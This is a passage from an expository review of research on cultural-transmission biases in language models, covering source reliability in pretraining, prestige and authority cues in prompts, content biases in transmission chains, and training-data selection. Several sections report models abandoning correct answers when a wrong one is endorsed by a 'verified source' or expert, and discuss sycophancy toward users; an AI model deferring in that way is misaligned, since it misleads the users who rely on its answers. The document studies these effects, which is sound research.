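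Jiménez and Mesoudi call the evidence for prestige-biased learning mixed. They expect the bias to be strongest when a task is difficult and matters to the learner, which may explain why it was absent for quotations that anyone could judge for themselves.

### What pretraining can learn about an author

The pretraining loss has no term for an author's standing, so it penalizes a wrong prediction equally whether the next word comes from a Nobel laureate or an anonymous forum user. But a source's reliability can affect the loss indirectly, because some documents help a model predict others.

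Suppose a travel guide and a gossip site both state whether people in various villages eat their main meal at noon or in the evening, and other documents mention meals in the same villages. The two times are equally common overall. The guide agrees with the other documents 90% of the time, while the gossip site agrees 50% of the time, which is no better than chance.

| How the model predicts mealtimes in the other documents | Average loss (nats) |
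|---|---|
| Ignores both sources and gives each mealtime 50% | 0.693 |
| Gives the guide's claim 90% | 0.325 |
| Gives the gossip site's claim 90% | 1.204 |

A model can lower its loss by relying on the guide's claims, and not the gossip site's, when it predicts other text about the villages. The gossip site's own sentences still count as much toward the loss as the guide's, so the model has to learn to predict them too.

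Prestige can also influence a model by making some claims more frequent in its training data. If a thousand web pages quote an admired chef's advice to eat at noon, the model trains on that advice a thousand times. A model that only matched frequencies would repeat the chef's advice more often than an unknown cook's, but the preference would come from the people who quoted the chef. To show a prestige bias in the model itself, a researcher has to hold the number of repetitions constant and vary only the source.

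### Random tags that mark reliable statements

Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, used invented source labels. They further trained Pythia 2.8B, an open pretrained model, in two stages on facts about 4,000 famous people. They replaced each name with a random string, so that Cleopatra might become "xyz". Some training documents were definitions stating whom a string stood for, and others were questions and answers, such as what xyz did (she was a queen).

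Each definition began with one of two tags, which were also random strings, so pretraining could not have given them a meaning. In the first stage, definitions with one tag always agreed with the questions and answers, while those with the other never did. A definition with the unreliable tag might identify "abc" as Socrates while the answers placed abc in the United Kingdom. The model could do better on the questions by using definitions with the reliable tag, much as it could use the travel guide.

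In the second stage, the researchers trained the model on definitions of new strings, which stood for people who had not appeared in the first stage. Equal numbers of these definitions had the reliable tag and the unreliable tag. This time all of them were correct, and the training data contained no questions about the new strings. Treating the tags differently gave the model no advantage in this stage, and its training loss was essentially the same for both kinds of definition.

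Even so, the model later answered questions about the new strings better if the definition had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically significant over 20 runs, and it was larger when the researchers asked directly who a string stood for. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning because the first stage of training changed how the model learned in the second, though nobody had designed it to.

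Further tests used less dependable tags. When the tags were unrelated to whether a definition was consistent, the model ignored them. When they were right 95% of the time, a source's general record outweighed the evidence about a particular definition, so the model absorbed false definitions with the reliable tag more than true ones with the unreliable tag.

The effect first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters in the Pythia family and grew with size. It also appeared in Llama 2 7B and the larger GPT-Neo models. Results for T5-3B, which has a different architecture, were unclear, partly because its accuracy fell during training. The effect doesn't depend on anything learned from ordinary text. A much smaller model trained from scratch on a number puzzle showed it weakly, and an image classifier showed it clearly on an equivalent task.

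One result does not fit the idea that the model had learned to give more weight to the reliable tag. The researchers marked some second-stage definitions with a third tag that the model had never seen. When asked directly who a string stood for, the model did better with this new tag than with the reliable one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain this. Learning to discount the unreliable tag would explain that tag's low score, but not why the new tag outscored one that had always marked correct definitions. When the researchers trained on the data from both stages together, the model did absorb definitions with the reliable tag more.

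The researchers propose two mechanisms, which could operate together. One concerns gradients, the directions in which training examples shift a model's weights. Before the model had seen any of the second-stage definitions, the researchers compared the gradient from each definition with the gradient from questions about the same person. The two pointed in more similar directions when the definition had the reliable tag, so learning such a definition should also improve the answers. Training on small batches of examples is thought to favour weights for which different examples have similar gradients. Consistent with this, the effect weakened with larger batches and almost vanished when each update used the whole dataset. But larger batches also made the model worse at everything, so the role of batch size is uncertain.

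The other proposal is that the model stores definitions with the two tags in different places and learns to retrieve mainly the reliable ones. If it did this by recalling the tag, its activations should reveal which tag a string had, but a simple classifier trained on those activations could not identify the tag. The model might still retrieve only from where the reliable definitions are stored, without representing the tag.

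Labels can also help when they mark something other than consistency. Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li in which adding a fixed string to the start of useful training documents, meaning those about subjects that came up frequently, made a model better at answering questions about those documents. In principle, a web address at the top of a page could serve as such a label in ordinary pretraining, but Krasheninnikov and colleagues used only artificial datasets and left real pretraining text to future work.

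This resembles reliability tracking more than prestige bias. The model had access to each tag's record of agreeing or disagreeing with other documents. In human terms, this is closer to judging demonstrators by their results than to noticing whom others admire. To test for prestige bias, a researcher could give two tags equally good records but have many other documents cite only one of them. If the model then learned more from documents with the cited tag, it would be responding to the citations themselves.

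A source can also agree with other documents and still be false. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that conspiracy theories could make a source look reliable by supporting one another. In Krestnikov's experiments, false answers that followed a consistent rule mostly kept their share of the probability a model assigned, which gives some reason for concern.

### Governments, newspapers and strangers

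After training, a model can also read source labels in its prompt. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models pairs of tables about fictional people, buildings, events and other things. The tables in each pair differed on one fact, such as a person's nationality, and the model had to choose which version to accept. Because everything was invented, the models could not rely on what they had learned in training.

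The researchers compared the probability that a model gave to one answer, A, with and without sources attached to the tables:

source preference = *P*(A with sources) − *P*(A without sources)

The experiment used 7,440 pairs of conflicting tables and showed each pair in both orders, so that any tendency to choose the first table would cancel out. The sources were fictional government agencies, newspapers, individuals and social media users.

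All 13 models preferred a claim with any source to one without. Overall, they ranked government agencies above newspapers, and newspapers above individuals and social media users. Eleven models preferred both government agencies and newspapers to individuals and social media users. When the researchers added an option to say the question could not be answered, 11 of the 13 models kept the same ranking.

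A government agency such as a civil registry has more prestige than a stranger, but it may also have better records of someone's nationality, so a model that favours it could be making a sensible inference. The popularity test is closer to prestige in Henrich and Gil-White's sense. All the models tended to favour newspapers with higher circulation and social media users with more followers. Circulation and follower counts measure how much attention people pay to a source and don't directly measure its accuracy.

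A large readership might be evidence of accuracy, just as being copied was in Brand and colleagues' quiz. A stricter test, modeled on their control condition, could state in the prompt that a user's followers had been assigned at random. A model that tracked accuracy should then ignore the follower count.

Personal characteristics had weaker effects. Most models slightly favoured people with academic titles, older people and women, as well as newspapers from the same place as the subject of the table. When the researchers asked directly which of two sources was more credible, the models usually showed the same preference as in their behaviour, but more strongly. However, a significant preference reversed in 38 of 195 comparisons, so a model's stated trust in sources is an imperfect guide to how it uses them.

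The models have 3 to 72 billion parameters and come from the Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, which are no longer recent. All had been post-trained, so their preferences could come from that stage as well as from their pretraining text.

### Counting people or counting text

Schuster and colleagues next compared the models' most preferred kind of source, a government agency, with the least preferred, social media users. Each supported a different version of a fact. The researchers strengthened the social media side in three ways and measured how much the models' preference changed.

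| Support for the social media version | Users | Copies of the table | Average change in preference (percentage points) | Version preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two users, each with a separate table | 2 | 2 | 33.9 | Social media |
| One user, with the same table twice | 1 | 2 | 30.0 | Social media |
| Two users, named above a single table | 2 | 1 | 6.2 | Government |

Repeating one user's table reversed the models' preference for the government agency, while naming a second user above the same table had little effect. A learner who weighed evidence would do nearly the opposite, responding to the second user and ignoring the repetition, because repeating one person's claim doesn't make it more likely to be true. A conformist would also respond to the number of people making the claim.

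This complicates the evidence for conformity in prompts. De Marzo and colleagues listed each agent's opinion separately, and Soffer and colleagues had each scripted participant repeat the wrong answer. In both experiments, each additional supporter added more text, so part of what looked like deference to a majority may have been a response to repetition. Repetition cannot explain all of it, because Soffer and colleagues' models followed the same repeated answer much less often when it came from another group. Banerjee and Moghaddas's models also responded to a stated number of peers, without a separate line for each.

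In future tests, researchers could vary the number of households that follow a practice separately from the number of sentences that mention it. For ten households, a prompt could describe each one in its own sentence or state once that six eat at noon. If a model's answer matches the majority only when the prompt contains six separate sentences about lunch at noon, the model is responding to the number of sentences rather than the number of households.

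Repetition also influences people. In the illusory truth effect, they rate a statement as more accurate if they have encountered it before, sometimes even when a less credible source made it. Schuster and colleagues' models, however, had both copies in context and could, in principle, have detected that they were identical and had the same author.

Telling the models to assess the sources and disregard simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. The researchers then trained Gemma 3 4B to give the same probabilities with a repeated table as it had originally given without one. With this training and an instruction to consider credibility, the effect of repetition fell by 79% in conflicts between a government source and an unattributed table, and the model kept about 73% of its original preference for the government source. The training used newspapers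 and individuals, so the improvement carried over to new kinds of source. It may not carry over to longer documents, where repeated claims are harder to recognise.

### Experts, verified sources and famous universities

Wrong information from an impressive source can also override what a model already knows. Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, gave 11 models multiple-choice questions in algebra, law and medicine. They added a line saying that someone with one of four levels of expertise thought a particular answer was right. As expertise rose, correct endorsements generally helped more and wrong ones did more harm. The pattern was especially clear for an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on medical exam questions. Without an endorsement, it answered 54.3% of them correctly.

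| Person endorsing an answer | Change in accuracy, correct endorsement (points) | Change in accuracy, wrong endorsement (points) |
|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | −12.7 | −1.9 |
| Third-year medical student | −4.9 | −3.3 |
| Chief medical resident | +11.6 | −9.3 |
| Board-certified physician | +38.1 | −35.6 |

The physician's opinion greatly raised the model's accuracy when it was correct and greatly lowered it when it was wrong. The first-year student's correct answers lowered the model's accuracy, as if the model avoided an option because a beginner had chosen it. Physicians know more medicine than first-year students, so some difference in weight is justified. In this experiment the physicians were wrong as often as the students, but the model processed each question separately and could not have learned that.

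Results for some other models are harder to interpret. Qwen2.5 14B answered only 29.5% of the algebra questions correctly without an endorsement, and endorsements of wrong answers raised its accuracy by 11 to 19 points. The researchers read the model's answer from the probabilities of the option letters, so the endorsement may have helped the model handle the format as well as suggesting an answer. The gain was still smallest when the endorsement of the wrong answer came from a professor.

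Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, told eight models that, "according to the verified source", a wrong answer to a trivia question was right, without naming an expert. In every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, this note overturned 45% to 88% of the answers that had been correct without it. In the five open models, hedged suggestions had less effect than claims of verification, so the mere mention of a wrong answer does not explain the result.

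The same wrong answer usually had less effect when a user who claimed to be an expert endorsed it than when a source did. Kumar and Chopra therefore argue that deference to sources is distinct from sycophancy towards users. To test this, they identified a direction in a model's activations associated with each kind of endorsement, then removed one direction at a time.

| Model | Direction removed | Change in agreement with a wrong source (points) | Change in agreement with a wrong user (points) |
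|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | Source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | User | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | User | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | Source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | User | 0.0 | −33.8 |

Removing the user direction left most of the deference to sources in place in all three models. But removing the source direction from OLMo 3.1 reduced its agreement with users about as much as removing the user direction did. In a fourth model, OLMo 2, the researchers could not separate deference to sources from the model's general assistant persona.

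These results weaken one argument that conformity comes from sycophancy. Zhang and Chen had found that pressure from a user and from a group changed activations in similar directions. But Kumar and Chopra's source and user directions were also very similar, with cosine similarities of 0.90 to 0.99 (1 means identical), and removing each one had a different effect. Similar activations therefore do not establish that two kinds of deference share a cause. The results also mean that training a model to contradict its users may leave it just as ready to believe a web page that describes itself as verified.

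The name of a famous university or journal is closer to prestige in the everyday sense than "verified", which is a claim about accuracy, or "physician", which implies training. Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache (2026), in *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models*, had four models rate applicants for jobs, scholarships, loans and other funding on a scale from 0 to 10. The applicants had identical credentials apart from the details the researchers varied. Those from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) scored 0.30 points higher than those from the University of Guayaquil in Ecuador. The ethnic origin of the applicants' names made no significant difference.

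Because MIT is also in a richer country, the researchers added a prestigious Mexican university and a little-known American one. Prestige then accounted for 0.19 points and country for 0.13. The journal in which applicants had published had a much larger effect, with a paper in *Nature* raising their scores by 1.94 points compared with one in *Neutrosophic Computing and Machine Learning*, a small journal that Leyva-Vázquez edits. This need not be a bias, because *Nature* rejects most of the papers it receives, so publication there is some evidence of the work's quality.

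The loan applications offer a rough test of spillover, since a university's academic reputation has little to do with whether a business will repay its debts. Prestige raised loan applicants' ratings by 0.28 points, more than in any of the other four kinds of application. But the margins of error overlap, and a degree from a selective university may be a fair sign of general ability, which is Jiménez and Mesoudi's other explanation for why prestige carries over from one domain to another.

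## Content biases and transmission-chain experiments

Learners with a content bias respond to a belief itself, whereas conformist learners respond to how many people hold it and prestige-biased learners to who holds it. In stories, content may be the stronger influence. Stubbersfield (2022), in *Content biases in three phases of cultural transmission*, describes an experiment in which a story's content affected what people passed on more than the storyteller's prestige did.

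Some content biases favour what is useful, as when people copy a tool because it works better. Stubbersfield focuses on five others, which favour material that is emotional, warns of threats, concerns relationships between people, fits stereotypes or is slightly counterintuitive, such as a story about a talking tree.

Content biases can affect what people choose to read or hear, what they remember, and what they choose to tell others. A preference may affect one of these but not another. For example, a detail that contradicts a stereotype may catch people's attention but drop out when they retell the story. When a language model summarises a text, only the choice of what to tell others has a close counterpart, because the user decides what the model reads and the whole text stays available while it writes.

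### Choosing variants and changing them

Content bias is easy to confuse with cultural attraction. Perez, Léger and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models*, associate the two ideas with the Californian and Parisian schools of research on cultural evolution, respectively. Californians such as Boyd and Richerson emphasise selection among variants, whereas Parisians such as Sperber emphasise the changes that people make during transmission, which push culture towards stable forms called attractors.

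The mealtime example shows how the two processes differ. Suppose that learners have a content bias for noon meals, so that each person who eats at noon influences them as much as 1.5 people who eat in the evening. If a share *p* eats at noon, the share in the next generation is:

*p*′ = 1.5*p* / (1.5*p* + 1 − *p*)

Now suppose instead that learners copy someone at random but sometimes get the custom wrong. Of those who copy an evening eater, 20% come away thinking that the meal was at noon, perhaps because noon seems the natural time for a large meal. Only 5% make the opposite mistake. The next share is then:

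*p*′ = 0.95*p* + 0.20(1 − *p*)

| Starting share who eat at noon | Content bias: next generation | Content bias: long run | Attraction: next generation | Attraction: long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 80% |
| 10% | 14% | 100% | 28% | 80% |
| 60% | 69% | 100% | 65% | 80% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 95% | 80% |

If 60% of people start out eating at noon, noon meals become more common under either a content bias or attraction. A content bias eventually eliminates evening meals, but it cannot introduce a custom that nobody has. Attraction can introduce noon meals where there were none, and it leaves a fifth of people eating in the evening whatever the starting share.

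### Stories passed from person to person

Psychologists have studied both processes with transmission chains, which Frederic Bartlett popularized in 1932. The first participant reads a text and later writes down what they remember. The second reads that version and does the same, as in the game of telephone. Researchers then check which parts of the original survive and how the rest has changed. Mesoudi and Whiten (2008) review this method and two others in *The multiple roles of cultural transmission experiments in understanding human cultural evolution*.

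Mesoudi, Whiten and Dunbar (2006), in *A bias for social information in human cultural transmission*, used transmission chains to test the idea that human intelligence evolved mainly to handle life in complex groups. If so, people should transmit social information better than other information. Some of the material was gossip, which they defined as information about intense relationships between third parties. The rest described one person's behaviour or the physical environment. Each chain was either all men or all women. The published data include the number of original statements each participant recalled.

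Gossip survived in greater quantity and with greater accuracy. The researchers controlled for coherence in a second experiment, because the gossip might have made a more coherent story, which would be easier to remember. Gossip kept its advantage, but everyday social interactions survived just as well, so the bias seems to favour social information in general and not only scandal.

As Stubbersfield points out, participants in such chains choose neither what they receive nor what they pass on, so the results mainly concern memory. Chains can preserve improvements as well as lose information. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) describes a 2021 experiment in which chains of eight people played unfamiliar video games. Each player had only two lives and left a message for the next player. The chains improved almost as well as individuals who had unlimited lives.

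### ChatGPT and five human experiments

Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, repeated five human experiments with the 9 January 2023 version of ChatGPT. They preregistered their hypotheses. For each experiment, they ran five chains of three steps, in which ChatGPT summarised the original story, then its own summary, then the summary of that summary. The prompt asked for a shorter version and allowed ChatGPT to omit information. The fourth experiment used consumer reports instead of stories and followed a slightly different procedure.

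The researchers recorded which details remained at each step. The coefficients below estimate differences in the proportion of details that ChatGPT kept, so 0.321 means that the proportion was about 32 percentage points higher for social details than for the others.

| Favoured material | Example | Compared with | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent with gender stereotypes | A wife cooks for a dinner with her husband's boss | The wife goes out for drinks with friends | 0.058 |
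| Negative | An air passenger sits near a man with a nasty cold | The passenger gets a seat in business class | 0.117 |
| Social | A student has an affair with a professor | The student oversleeps and misses a lecture | 0.321 |
| Threat-related | A running shoe can cause sprained ankles | The shoe's fabric may smell | 0.523 |
| Negative, social or biologically counterintuitive | The hairs of a character's chin turn into spiders | Other details in two invented creation myths | 0.076 |

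All five results were statistically significant and agreed with those from people. In the consumer reports, ChatGPT also kept more negative statements than neutral ones, even without the threats (0.070).

The story about the flight also contained ambiguous details, such as a man taking an old woman's bag, who might be helping or robbing her. Like people, ChatGPT mostly interpreted such details negatively (0.183). This resembles cultural attraction more than selection, because the summary changed a detail instead of keeping or dropping it.

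ChatGPT differed from people in two respects. It kept gossip better than ordinary social information, whereas Mesoudi and colleagues' participants had transmitted both equally well. Acerbi and Stubbersfield suggest that ChatGPT may have favoured emotional, and especially negative, social details, since the gossip in their story was mostly negative. ChatGPT also favoured stereotype-consistent details from the first step, whereas in the human experiment inconsistent details had an advantage early in the chain and lost it later.

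The researchers attribute this second difference to the training text, which may mostly fit stereotypes. Memory could also explain it. Later research with people suggested that the preference for stereotype-consistent details comes from how people communicate, not from what they remember. People may therefore pass on surprising details at first because they remember them, while ChatGPT did not need to remember anything.

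As in the human experiments, most of the change happened in the first step, and the summaries were fairly stable after that. A single summary was enough to produce the preferences, so the later steps in the chain contributed little.

The first three experiments used one story each. ChatGPT summarised each story in much the same way across five chains, but this is weak evidence about how it would summarise other stories. The original studies had also analysed their data in different ways, so the comparison can show whether ChatGPT's preferences, such as its preference for bad news, ran in the same direction as people's, but not whether they were stronger or weaker.

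### Where the preferences could come from

People may have evolved some of these biases because overlooking a threat does more harm than overlooking good news. ChatGPT has no such evolutionary history. Acerbi and Stubbersfield argue that a language model's bias "can only be a product of its training material". Over many generations, people have been more likely to repeat and write down gossip, stereotypes and information about threats, so such content should be common in the text that models learn from.

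How often people include negative events in summaries, reviews and retellings is more relevant to a model's summaries than how often such events appear in its training text overall. The model already has the story's events in its prompt, and it could not work out which half to keep from the fact that, say, 70% of the events in its training text were negative. If people keep the nasty cold and leave out the business-class seat, a model that matches frequencies in context will do the same. Its output would then show a content bias, even though the model added no preference to those of the writers.

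There is some evidence that overall frequency does not decide what models keep. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) tested this by checking which questions a summary could still answer. Only 26% of the documents in a collection of medical trial reports gave information about adverse effects, yet models consistently kept that information in their summaries. A researcher could separate imitation from exaggeration by asking people to summarise Acerbi and Stubbersfield's stories to the same length as the model's summaries. If the model kept more of the bad news than people did, it would be exaggerating the human bias.

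The prompt is another possible source of these preferences. Acerbi and Stubbersfield thought their instruction to shorten the story was unlikely to produce them by itself, but they did not vary the wording. Wording can affect how much a story changes. In preliminary simulations, Perez, Léger and colleagues found that groups of agents told to repeat stories kept them similar, while groups told to make their stories as different as possible did not. These simulations did not test whether wording changes the preference for negative or social details.

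ChatGPT may also have favored some details because they mattered more. The consumer reports produced the largest coefficient, but the task there was to help a friend who wanted to buy the product, and a warning about sprained ankles is more useful to a buyer than a remark about smelly fabric. Likewise, an affair with a professor probably affects the rest of a story more than the weather does. Mesoudi and colleagues controlled for coherence in their second experiment, but this was harder for Acerbi and Stubbersfield because they combined the four original texts into a single story.

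Under dual-inheritance theory's definition, a preference for important details is also a content bias, but it leads to different predictions than a general preference for gossip. Suppose a story includes a storm that closes the only road to an exam and a student's affair that doesn't affect the plot. A summariser that prefers important details should keep the storm, while one that prefers gossip should keep the affair.

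Finally, the January 2023 version of ChatGPT was a post-trained assistant. OpenAI's raters may have preferred summaries that kept certain details, and nobody can tell how much those preferences contributed to the results without testing the pretrained version. A later study of longer chains compared pretrained and post-trained models, but on different properties of the text.

### The telephone game over fifty steps

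Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran 50-step chains with six models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 70B. Each chain began with one of 20 human-written texts, taken from scientific abstracts, news articles and social media comments. Each chain also used one of three tasks, in which the model at every step rephrased the text it received without changing its meaning, wrote a new text inspired by it, or continued it. The study included five chains for each combination of model, starting text and task, for a total of 1,800.

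Software scored every text for toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length. The researchers then fitted a straight line that predicted a text's final score from its initial one:

final score = *I* + *s* × initial score

If *s* is 1, initial differences between texts persist in full. If it is 0, the initial score makes no difference to the prediction. Repeating the process with any *s* between −1 and 1 leads to a fixed point, which the researchers call the attractor:

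position = *I* / (1 − *s*)

strength = 1 − *s*

The attraction example with mealtimes has the same form, with *I* = 0.20 and *s* = 0.75, so the attractor is at 0.80 and its strength is 0.25.

Every combination of model, task and property had an attractor by this measure. Attraction was strongest when models continued a text, weaker when they took inspiration from it and weakest when they rephrased it. Toxicity had stronger attractors than the other properties, and it quickly fell to almost zero. The two open-ended tasks led to more positive text than rephrasing.

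One starting text was an angry, insulting message to a former friend. After GPT-3.5 rephrased it 50 times, the writer still ended the friendship, but politely. In a separate chain of 50 continuations, the text became a loving tribute to a friend who had died.

Strength can be high on this measure even if texts don't become alike. When a model continued a text, it passed on only its own new words, so the next model never saw the original. After a few steps, the original could have little effect on the score even if the later texts varied widely, which would put the slope near zero and the strength near 1. The attractor's estimated position can also be misleading. For the two Llama models, positivity scores split into two clusters. If half the chains ended at −0.9 and half at +0.9, regardless of where they started, the formula would put the attractor at 0, where there are no texts. The researchers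 also plotted the full distributions, which are a better guide in such cases.

Raising the sampling temperature strengthened attraction when Llama 3 8B rephrased texts or took inspiration from them, but not when it continued them. Perez and colleagues suggest that a higher temperature loosens the constraints of the task. A model that strays further from its input at each step also loses traces of the original faster. This could reconcile the result with the effect of temperature on majorities, which seems to conflict with it because a higher temperature flattens a model's probabilities.

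The study compared pretrained and post-trained versions of two models, Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 3 70B. Post-training made texts shorter and harder to read in the long run, but it hardly changed the levels at which toxicity and positivity settled. It strengthened the pull towards low toxicity and weakened the pull towards a particular level of difficulty. Some of the tendency towards inoffensive text therefore seems to predate post-training, possibly because developers had already filtered the training data. The study did not measure preferences for gossip or bad news, so it does not establish where ChatGPT's preference for them comes from.

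Unlike in Acerbi and Stubbersfield's experiment, later steps often mattered, especially for the open-ended tasks. When the task was to take inspiration from a text, Mistral 7B's output was less toxic than Llama 3 8B's after one step but much more toxic after nine. A developer who tested only single answers could therefore choose the wrong model for a system in which models repeatedly rewrite each other's text.

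### Emotions in a newer model

Recent work tests the same ideas with new material rather than the 2023 stories, so it is not a strict replication. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) used Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash to run 100 chains of 100 steps each from every starting text. At each step, they prompted the model to share the important parts of a message with another AI agent.

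The researchers tracked 26 details in a news article about library renovations. About nine survived, and most of the loss came in the first 20 steps. The name of the city always survived. Quotations, percentages and expressions of doubt usually disappeared within a few steps, so a claim that costs were "likely to increase" could become a plain statement that they would.

The starting texts differed only in how confident they sounded, and they moved towards the same moderate level. The range of their confidence scores shrank from 4.8 points to 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 10. Dropping details alone would not make a cautious text more confident and an overconfident one more cautious, so the result is good evidence of attraction.

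The researchers also wrote five versions of a social media post about changing jobs, each expressing a different emotion. A language model judged which of the five emotions best described each later version. After the 100 steps, Gemini rewrote the message once more, this time for a human reader.

| Original emotion | Still present after 10 steps | After 100 steps | After rewriting for a human reader |
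|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 100% | 96% | 27% |
| Anger | 99% | 94% | 59% |
| Joy | 100% | 89% | 92% |
| Hope | 38% | 32% | 24% |
| Disgust | 16% | 4% | 1% |

Negative emotions had no general advantage here. Anxiety and anger lasted about as well as joy but became milder, and disgust almost vanished. Most of the posts that had expressed disgust came to express hope. People seem to respond differently to disgust, at least when choosing what to read. In a study that Stubbersfield reviews, participants were more likely to pick an urban legend if its headline was disgusting.

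These results are consistent with those from ChatGPT, because each post expressed one main emotion, whereas good and bad events in the flight story competed for space in the same summary. Another experiment by Ghafouri and Ferrara suggests that such competition matters. They gave Gemini arguments about housing and about a controversial speaker at a university. Some were the kind that people readily think of and find persuasive, such as housing costs, and others were weaker, such as the effect of denser housing on car emissions.

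When strong and weak arguments appeared in the same text, an average of 25% of the key concepts in the strong arguments survived, compared with 14% in the weak ones. The difference nearly disappeared when each argument was passed on separately. Arguments for and against a proposal survived equally well overall. These results are consistent with the model ranking the parts of a text by importance, as it had been prompted to do. A fair test of negativity bias in newer models would therefore need good and bad events in the same story.

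Anxiety had survived 100 steps between AI agents, but a single request to address a human reader removed it from most of the messages (last column of the table). Ghafouri and Ferrara suggest that the request activates training to be helpful, which leads the model to write more positively. But people also soften bad news for their readers, and a model could have learned this in pretraining. The experiment did not include a model with only pretraining, which could have helped decide between these explanations.

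Models also lean towards the positive when they write stories instead of relaying them. The survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) reports that their stories are more uniformly positive and less emotionally intense than people's. *Evaluating LLM Story Generation through Large-scale Network Analysis of Social Structures* (2025) found that their characters also have more positive relationships. A model could thus favour bad news when it shortens someone else's story and good news when it writes its own, so evidence from one task is a poor guide to the other.

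### Invented languages

Stories carry a lot of meaning that a language model already knows from its training text, a problem that invented languages largely avoid. In iterated learning, each learner sees only what the previous one produced. As *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* explains, mathematical models predict that the material will drift from the original evidence towards what the learners already expect. If people and language models expect different things, their languages should develop differently.

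Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and Verhoef (2024), in *Searching for Structure*, tested this with Llama 3 70B. They used an artificial language with words for 27 pictures, which varied in shape, colour and number and were described to the model in text. The words started as random strings such as "watopo", with no part that stood for a colour or a shape. Two copies of the model saw 15 of the words in their prompts and then played a guessing game in which one named a picture and the other had to identify it among several. After each turn, the new word replaced the old one in the prompt.

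Over four rounds, the words gained structure. In one language, "su" came to mean a single object and "pepi" a pair. The words also grew longer, whereas people in similar experiments usually shorten theirs. The researchers then ran six chains of eight generations, in which each new pair learned from the words of the previous one. The language became much easier for the model to reproduce after just one generation, as it does with people. But the share of distinct words fell from 71% to 52%, so many pictures shared a name.

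The researchers attribute the long and ambiguous words to the model's lack of memory limits. They also always used the model's most probable output, and the model is more likely to repeat a word once it has appeared twice in the prompt. They passed only the more structured vocabulary from each pair to the next generation, so the growth of structure along the chains does not come entirely from the model.

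A second study, *Shaping Shared Languages* (Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues, 2025), compared 15 pairs of people, 15 pairs of models and 15 mixed pairs. The pairs developed languages by playing the game together, without passing them on to new learners. In the final test, 84% of people's words were distinct, compared with 62% of the models'. People's words were also shorter, and the order of their parts varied more.

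The mixed pairs' languages ended up closer to those of people in word length and variety. The researchers had told the 15 people in these pairs that their partner was human, and nine believed it. The mixed pairs understood each other less often than the others, though they were still improving when the game ended. Kouwenhoven and colleagues conclude that the model was the more flexible partner. It copied its partner's words into its prompt and generalised from them, so human preferences could shape the language even though the model's preferences differed.

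### Transmission without learning

Each participant in a human chain is a different person, whereas a chain built from one model with fixed weights applies the same preferences at every step. It is like one person rewriting a story over and over, each time forgetting that they wrote the previous version. Such chains can show which details a model keeps under a given prompt and how small preferences add up over many steps. But running several chains with the same model cannot show how much models differ.

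They are also an uncertain substitute for human chains. In *Bias Cascade*, Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested models on 30 experiments based on classic human studies. They found that models can judge social behaviour accurately and still fail to reproduce the results when they simulate the participants. The failures were worse when the effect depended on a longer chain of causes. A model may therefore state correctly that people enjoy gossip but not pass it on as people would.

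The chains are even weaker evidence about pretraining. No weights change when ChatGPT summarises a story, so the experiment cannot show whether a model learns a threatening claim more readily than a dull one. A model could favour threats in its summaries despite having learned both kinds of claim equally well. It could also learn threats more easily but leave them out of its summaries because its developers rewarded cheerful answers.

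When researchers train each generation on the previous one's output, as in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026), the weights change, but the results reflect both what models learn and how they generate text. A more direct test would train a model on equal numbers of invented threatening and neutral claims, matched for length, wording and repetition, and compare how well it learned each kind. Krestnikov's experiments did something similar for truth, and correct answers had no general advantage at equal frequency. For threats, researchers would also need to train some models from scratch, because a model already trained on ordinary text might predict certain threats more easily, and so learn them more easily, just because people often write about them.

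## Selection by the people who build the model

The developers of a commercial chatbot choose which websites to draw on, discard most of the pages, delete copies and later reward some answers over others. They don't balance the numbers of threatening and neutral claims in the training text, as an experimenter can. A person who learns from neighbours does much of this selection themselves, by listening to some and ignoring others. A model can come to rely on some sources more than others during training, but it cannot skip a page in its training data or seek out one that its developers discarded.

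### Votes, links and reference texts

OpenAI trained GPT-2 (2019) on web pages that Reddit users had recommended. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) reports that a page outside Wikipedia qualified if a Reddit post with at least 3 karma linked to it. Karma is roughly the number of votes for a post minus the number against. The rule resembles prestige bias because OpenAI relied on other people's approval instead of judging each page. But users voted on posts, not authors, and karma above 3 gave a page no extra weight.

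A few well-known sources still dominated. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) examined an open replica of this corpus and found that 1% of its 311,000 web domains supplied 75% of the documents. The BBC and the Guardian supplied the most.

For GPT-3, released in 2020, OpenAI gave Wikipedia and books extra influence by treating them as examples of good writing. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) describes how the developers filtered Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, by similarity to English Wikipedia, two collections of books and GPT-2's corpus. A page that had never been shared on Reddit could now enter the training data if it resembled an encyclopedia article.

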